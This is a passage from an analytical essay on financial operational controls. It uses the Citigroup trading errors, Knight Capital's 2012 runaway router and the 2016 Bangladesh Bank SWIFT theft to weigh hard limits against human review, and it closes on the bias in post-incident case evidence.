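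The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing at 09:07 that a separate risk display showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. The trader then needed several attempts to cancel the order.

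Citigroup had already had trouble with unranked alerts in May 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that an exchange rejected two matching Citigroup orders, one to buy and one to sell 3.5 million shares, because both were too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part. It found the rejected sale only after the day's closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The desk worked through its alerts one after another because the system didn't rank them by size or urgency and didn't link the two orders.

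A hard limit on the total value of an order would have stopped all the sales in 2022. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and the London desk adopted it 11 days after the incident. That limit is 69 times the value of the trade the trader intended and less than 1% of the value entered, so it would stop very large mistakes and rarely obstruct real business. But it would let through a $58 million order entered as $580 million. A limit low enough to stop that mistake might also block real trades, so a person has to judge such orders. A warning is more likely to help that person if it appears rarely and states the order's total value.

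Hard limits also need to be reviewed, because people have little reason to look again at a limit they have loosened, as with an exclusion in a security rule. The trading software suspended a stock when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident on 2 May, when the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

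### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Citigroup trader could stop the selling after recognising the mistake. At Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, senior staff noticed a problem early but didn't know the cause.

In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the failure to a software update. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight's router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012, it began replacing Power Peg with new code that used the same on-off setting. A technician missed one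 of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight didn't require a second person to check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The order gives no figure for similar emails on ordinary days, so it is hard to know how much these stood out.

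After the market opened, the eighth server received customer orders with the shared setting turned on. It kept buying and selling shares for orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

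Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. That account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or give automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second.

Technicians then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

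No reviewer could have approved 1,500 trades a second. Even if a supervisor had noticed the problem and switched the system off in five minutes, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate. An automatic stop could have acted within seconds, and Knight already had one for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Choosing the limit is harder, because the account held positions from several sources and a firm-wide halt at $2 million in positions might often have interrupted legitimate trading. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the system after about 41 seconds if the positions grew evenly.

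The SEC also thought that a person could have averted the failure by double-checking the update. Checking eight servers is a small task, and a person can do it before the market opens, without having to keep up with trading. The case is good evidence for combining human review of changes to a system with automatic limits on what the system does while it runs.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to add such limits. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million for the 2012 failure, its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

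### Bangladesh Bank and the name Jupiter

Unlike the cases at Citigroup and Knight, the theft from Bangladesh's central bank involved deliberate deception. In February 2016, hackers broke into the bank's computers and ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held most of its foreign reserves, to pay out $951 million. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the orders as "fraudulently authenticated". They passed authentication on SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages, because the hackers sent them from the Bangladeshi bank's own connection.

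The most detailed account of what happened in New York is a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, based on documents and on sources at several institutions. The New York Fed declined to answer their questions about the theft. About ten of its employees processed payment requests from foreign central banks. They might review hundreds a day by hand, but most payments went through automatically. When there was a problem, staff mainly checked the format, the authentication, and possible breaches of sanctions or money-laundering rules. They usually looked for unusual payments the day after the request.

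| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February, from 9:55 a.m. | 35 orders arrive over about four hours. All lack the name of an intermediary bank, and New York rejects them. |
| Later on Thursday | The hackers correct the format and send the orders again. Five go through, for $101 million. |
| End of Thursday | Staff send a query about 12 orders. In Dhaka, it is nearly 4 a.m. on the first day of the weekend. |
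| Friday | Staff begin a full manual review and send two more queries. |
| Saturday, about 1:30 a.m. | Employees in Dhaka manage to print the messages and discover the theft. |
| Saturday | Dhaka emails, phones and faxes New York, using contacts that staff monitor only on weekdays. |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Dhaka reports the fake orders through SWIFT. |
| Monday evening | New York tells Dhaka that it has alerted the intermediary banks. |

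The New York Fed held back the other 30 orders, worth $850 million according to Fortune (2016). Many of the orders named a Philippine bank whose address included the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Neither was connected to the theft, but the match made staff examine the orders more closely. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Reuters that it was a "total fluke" that the hackers didn't get the full amount.

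The match on the word "Jupiter" doesn't explain why the New York Fed paid five orders and stopped 30. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune, gives the Fed's explanation that it stopped the 30 for a sanctions review and suspected fraud only afterwards. But according to Das and Spicer, four of the five paid orders also contained "Jupiter", and their sources date the alarm about the name to Friday, after those payments. A source close to Bangladesh Bank added that the false names on the paid orders also appeared on some of the blocked ones. The coincidence may explain why people looked harder, but the public accounts don't establish why the Fed treated the two groups of orders differently on Thursday.

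Once reviewers looked at the orders, they noticed more than a sanctions filter could. Their query on Thursday mentioned that the payments went to individuals. In the eight months to January, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment orders, fewer than two per working day, and none to an individual. Now it had sent 35 in one morning, mostly to individuals. Human review probably saved much of the $850 million, but reviewers examined the orders closely in part because of a filter designed for another purpose.

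A simple rule could have directed their attention better. Holding every payment from this customer to an individual would have stopped four of the five orders that the New York Fed paid, without a false alarm on any of the previous 285. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the true false-alarm rate would probably have been below about 1%. However, the rule on payments to individuals is easy to choose in hindsight. The New York Fed had about 250 account holders, each with different habits, and thieves who knew the rule could have used the names of organisations. The fifth order already named one, a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, and its $20 million came back because the order had misspelled "foundation".

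The reviewers also needed an answer from the customer. The hackers had disabled the printer for SWIFT messages in Dhaka, and an employee there assumed it was an ordinary fault and went home. The lack of a reply did no harm on the 30 held orders because the money stayed in the account. But the delay gave the thieves time to move the $81 million from the four payments to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos. Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019) against the Philippine bank alleges that the thieves chose the weekend and New York's almost instant transfer system for this reason.

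The New York Fed denied making mistakes and argued that its clients and SWIFT were mainly responsible for preventing unauthorised orders. In an internal document, Bangladesh Bank called the New York Fed's handling of the orders a "major lapse". The New York Fed later opened a 24-hour hotline for account holders and began confirming Bangladesh Bank's orders by voice before paying them. But Fortune (2016) reported in August that the two banks already planned to withdraw the extra security measures and rely on SWIFT alone.

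Such calls to Bangladesh Bank would have taken little staff time. If all 250 account holders sent orders at the same rate, ten-minute calls about every order would occupy about a dozen people. Larger central banks probably send many more orders, so the calls would require more staff, and each payment would have to wait for someone to answer the phone.

### Why four failures give no failure rate

Regulators and reporters investigated these events because they went badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often a control fails. Suppose a trading desk mistypes 50 orders a year and warnings catch 49. The warnings work 98% of the time, but an official notice would describe only the one they missed. Citigroup's New York desk had its limit on total order value for nine years before the London incident. A count of the orders the limit stopped in that time, and of how many were legitimate, would be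 better evidence for hard limits than the failure in London.

A single case can disprove the claim that a safeguard always works and show how it failed, but it is weaker evidence about what would have worked instead. The FCA's conclusion that a $4 billion limit would have blocked a $444 billion order requires little more than comparing the two amounts. The SEC's view that Knight could have prevented its losses by including the 97 emails in its monitoring depends on how staff would have reacted to them. Those emails also look more important in hindsight than they could have at 8:01 that morning.

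The documents are biased because regulators write them to justify penalties, and firms have reasons to settle without contesting every detail. Citigroup received a 30% discount on its fines for settling early. The fullest evidence may also remain unavailable to the public. In April 2026, Masley (2026), the New York judge in Bangladesh Bank's continuing suit, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, sealed a group of documents, partly because they could expose the Philippine bank's internal systems and investigation methods. In Bangladesh, the investigators' report on the theft had been delayed for the hundredth time by November, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

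Successful reviews rarely leave a public record. When an analyst stops a fraudulent transfer, the bank has little reason to publish the details, and no regulator investigates. The return of the $20 million from Sri Lanka is well documented only because the transfer was part of a much larger theft.
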